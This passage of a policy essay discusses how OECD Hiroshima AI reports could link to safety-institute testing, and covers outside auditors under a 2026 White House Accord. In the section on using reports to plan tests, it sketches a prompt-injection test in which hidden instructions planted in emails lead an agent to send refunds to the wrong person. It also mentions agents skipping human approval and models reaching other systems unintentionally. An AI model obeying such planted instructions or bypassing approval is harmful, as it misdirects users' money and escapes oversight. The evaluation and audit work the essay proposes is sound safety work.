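The answers to these questions would help readers interpret government tests, even though none of the questions is about those tests. If an institute finds that a model is good at hacking, for example, a reader could judge the danger much better by knowing whether the developer's safety team has the power to delay the launch.

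Bogen and colleagues proposed letting readers filter reports by type of organisation, size and topic. A bank could then compare large model developers' answers to a single question without reading about consultancies. Bogen and colleagues also suggested layered reports, with a plain summary for general readers and a technical annex for experts. Entries like the sample above would fit well in the annex.

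The Brookings review recommends that reports disclose any independent audit but doesn't propose that the OECD require one. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, donate to Brookings, though the review states that donations did not influence its findings. The modest recommendation on audits may also have been the realistic one, given how the OECD describes its own role.

Bogen and colleagues also suggest that companies could update their reports after a major change, such as a big jump in capability or a serious incident, instead of on a rigid cycle. This could do more to bring reports and tests together, because an institute is also most likely to be testing at those times. A report updated at a launch could describe the model that the institute had just examined.

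### Using reports to plan tests

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) makes the most direct proposal for connecting the two. Its fifth step calls for work on evaluations to draw on both the safety institutes and the Hiroshima reports. The roadmap argues that evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in practice. Models can get inflated scores, and test environments can differ from the places where people use AI. It also argues that better evaluations would help customers decide what to trust and give policymakers firmer evidence. Lee Tiedrich is a professor who also runs a consultancy, and the roadmap appeared on the OECD's blog with a notice that its views are not necessarily the OECD's.

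Reports could help most by showing institutes how to make their tests more like real use. Suppose several companies report that their agents read customers' emails and can issue refunds. An institute could build a test with a mock inbox and payment system, plant hidden instructions in some of the emails, and count how often the agent sends money to the wrong person. Without the reports, its staff might test the same model on hacking puzzles and learn little about this risk.

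An institute could also pick out claims it can check. If a company ticks the box for human approval of sensitive actions, testers could give its agent a task that needs such an action and see whether it waits for approval. They could look for omissions too. If a developer writes at length about biological risk but hardly mentions agents, it may have a gap in its testing or may just have written a poor report, and a short test could help show which.

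The benefit would vary a lot between institutes. UK AISI has seen OpenAI's unpublished monitoring designs, so it would learn little about that company from a public questionnaire. An institute with fewer contacts might learn much more, especially about companies that build products on other firms' models. Testers would have to avoid relying on the reports to decide what to test, because a company will naturally write most about the risks it handles well.

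### When a test contradicts a report

The OECD can ask a company for non-public supporting information, and it can delist one that gave inaccurate information or acted out of line with its report. Together, these rules could work as follows:

1. An institute finds something that conflicts with a company's report and tells the company.
2. The company corrects the report or disputes the finding.
3. If they can't agree, the OECD asks the company for evidence, such as test records or a letter from the institute.
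4. The OECD publishes a dated correction, or removes the company if it refuses to correct a clear error.

The OECD's current rules include only the request for evidence and the delisting. The other steps would be new, and someone would have to decide whether an institute may share a confidential finding with the OECD.

Contradictions would probably be rare, because so many answers are too general to contradict. One could arise if a company reported that it limited internet access during tests but the connection was open by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Delisting a company for an honest error would discourage others from giving specific answers, so asking for a correction would be better. The OECD could delist only companies that knew their answers were false or refused to correct them.

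### Auditors under the White House Accord

Outside auditors offer another way to check what companies report. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House later listed under SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord calls for four layers of control:

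1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

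According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which follows the accord's text closely, the auditor is to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The article does not mention the OECD's reports or any duty to publish the auditor's findings.

An auditor inside the company could still check things that reports and government tests both miss. For example, a company may report that it limits internet access during its tests. Neither the OECD's checks nor a test on an institute's own computers would show whether those limits work. An auditor could inspect the network settings and try to make an outside connection, and might well have found Anthropic's open connection this way.

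The Accord set no dates, so the companies agreed on some in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they will hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has settled the standards its controls should meet. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditors' purpose only as "to monitor model safety", which is vaguer than the Accord.

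The Accord is voluntary, and opinions of it differ. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a route to self-regulation but sees open questions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is a good one because a company that can hire any auditor may choose an undemanding one.

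Before the companies signed, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had proposed conditions for such work in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to use several evaluators with full editorial control over their findings. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the result. Evaluators should also be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had, which is much the same information as in the sample entry.

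Anthropic has gone further than the Accord's text in one respect. In October 2026 it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether this approach will create meaningful oversight. This doubt is reasonable because Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and could end the arrangement. But outsiders will be able to compare METR's published findings with the company's own account.

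The Accord and the OECD's framework cover only some of the same companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in both. Meta, Nvidia and xAI have promised audits under the Accord but have never filed an OECD report, while Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere have filed reports but did not sign the Accord. For the three companies in both schemes, the OECD could add fields for the auditor's name and the audit's scope, date and main findings, much as Bogen and colleagues proposed. Under the yearly rule, Anthropic's next report is due by about June 2027 and OpenAI's by about September, so there is time to add these fields.

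### The main obstacles

Companies and governments are most likely to raise secrecy as the obstacle, and some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help an attacker. Anthropic responds that trusted evaluators can see what the public can't and then publish their conclusions. This works for auditors, and it could work for institutes if they were willing to publish more. The company isn't always the one withholding findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave some of the testing by CAISI and UK AISI as an example.

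The US government has been especially secretive about how it vets AI models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the process. Taylor suggests that CAISI have a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones. Companies could then cite the public results in their reports, while the sensitive tests could stay secret.

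Institutes also depend on developers' goodwill for access. If UK AISI publicly contradicted a company's report, the company could refuse it access to the next model. The risk is smaller if an institute confirms only plain facts, such as which model it tested and when, and both sides agree to this before the test. The EU's code of practice helps by setting terms in advance. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must normally use independent external evaluators and give them enough access, information and time. They may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts without permission.

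Companies that feared ranking in the first round had reason to, but the AI Safety Index suggests that many can accept it. The panel's highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, yet five companies still answered the survey, including Z.ai, which got a D-. This evidence is imperfect because answering the survey counts towards a company's grade, and xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026. The OECD could avoid the concern about ranking by offering filters and leaving the grading to others. One of the index's 37 indicators already covers whether a company has filed a Hiroshima report, and others cover outside testing.

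More fields would mean more work, but most small firms could skip the entry because few have a model that an institute would test. A firm that builds on another company's model could link to the developer's entry instead of asking for the details. The Brookings review also proposes a separate "HAIP-lite" form for organisations that struggle with the full one. Secrecy can also be a burden. Smaller AI developers were unhappy that the US testing rules were private, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

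The OECD and the institutes don't appear to have a formal link. The OECD's published rules give the institutes no part in checking reports, and neither side seems to have announced an agreement to share information. The closest thing to a link is the question in version 2.0 about whether an institute was involved in a company's testing. In February 2026 the OECD also co-hosted a panel discussion in New Delhi on how reporting templates, outside assurance and joint work on testing could complement national policies.

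Linking the reports to government tests should not be hard, since seven of the ten members of the institutes' network are OECD countries. Their governments could ask the network to confirm each "yes" to the question about institutes, without disclosing any test results. Each institute could also act alone by publishing a list of the models it has tested, with the dates and the kind of access it had, so that readers could check companies' reports against it.
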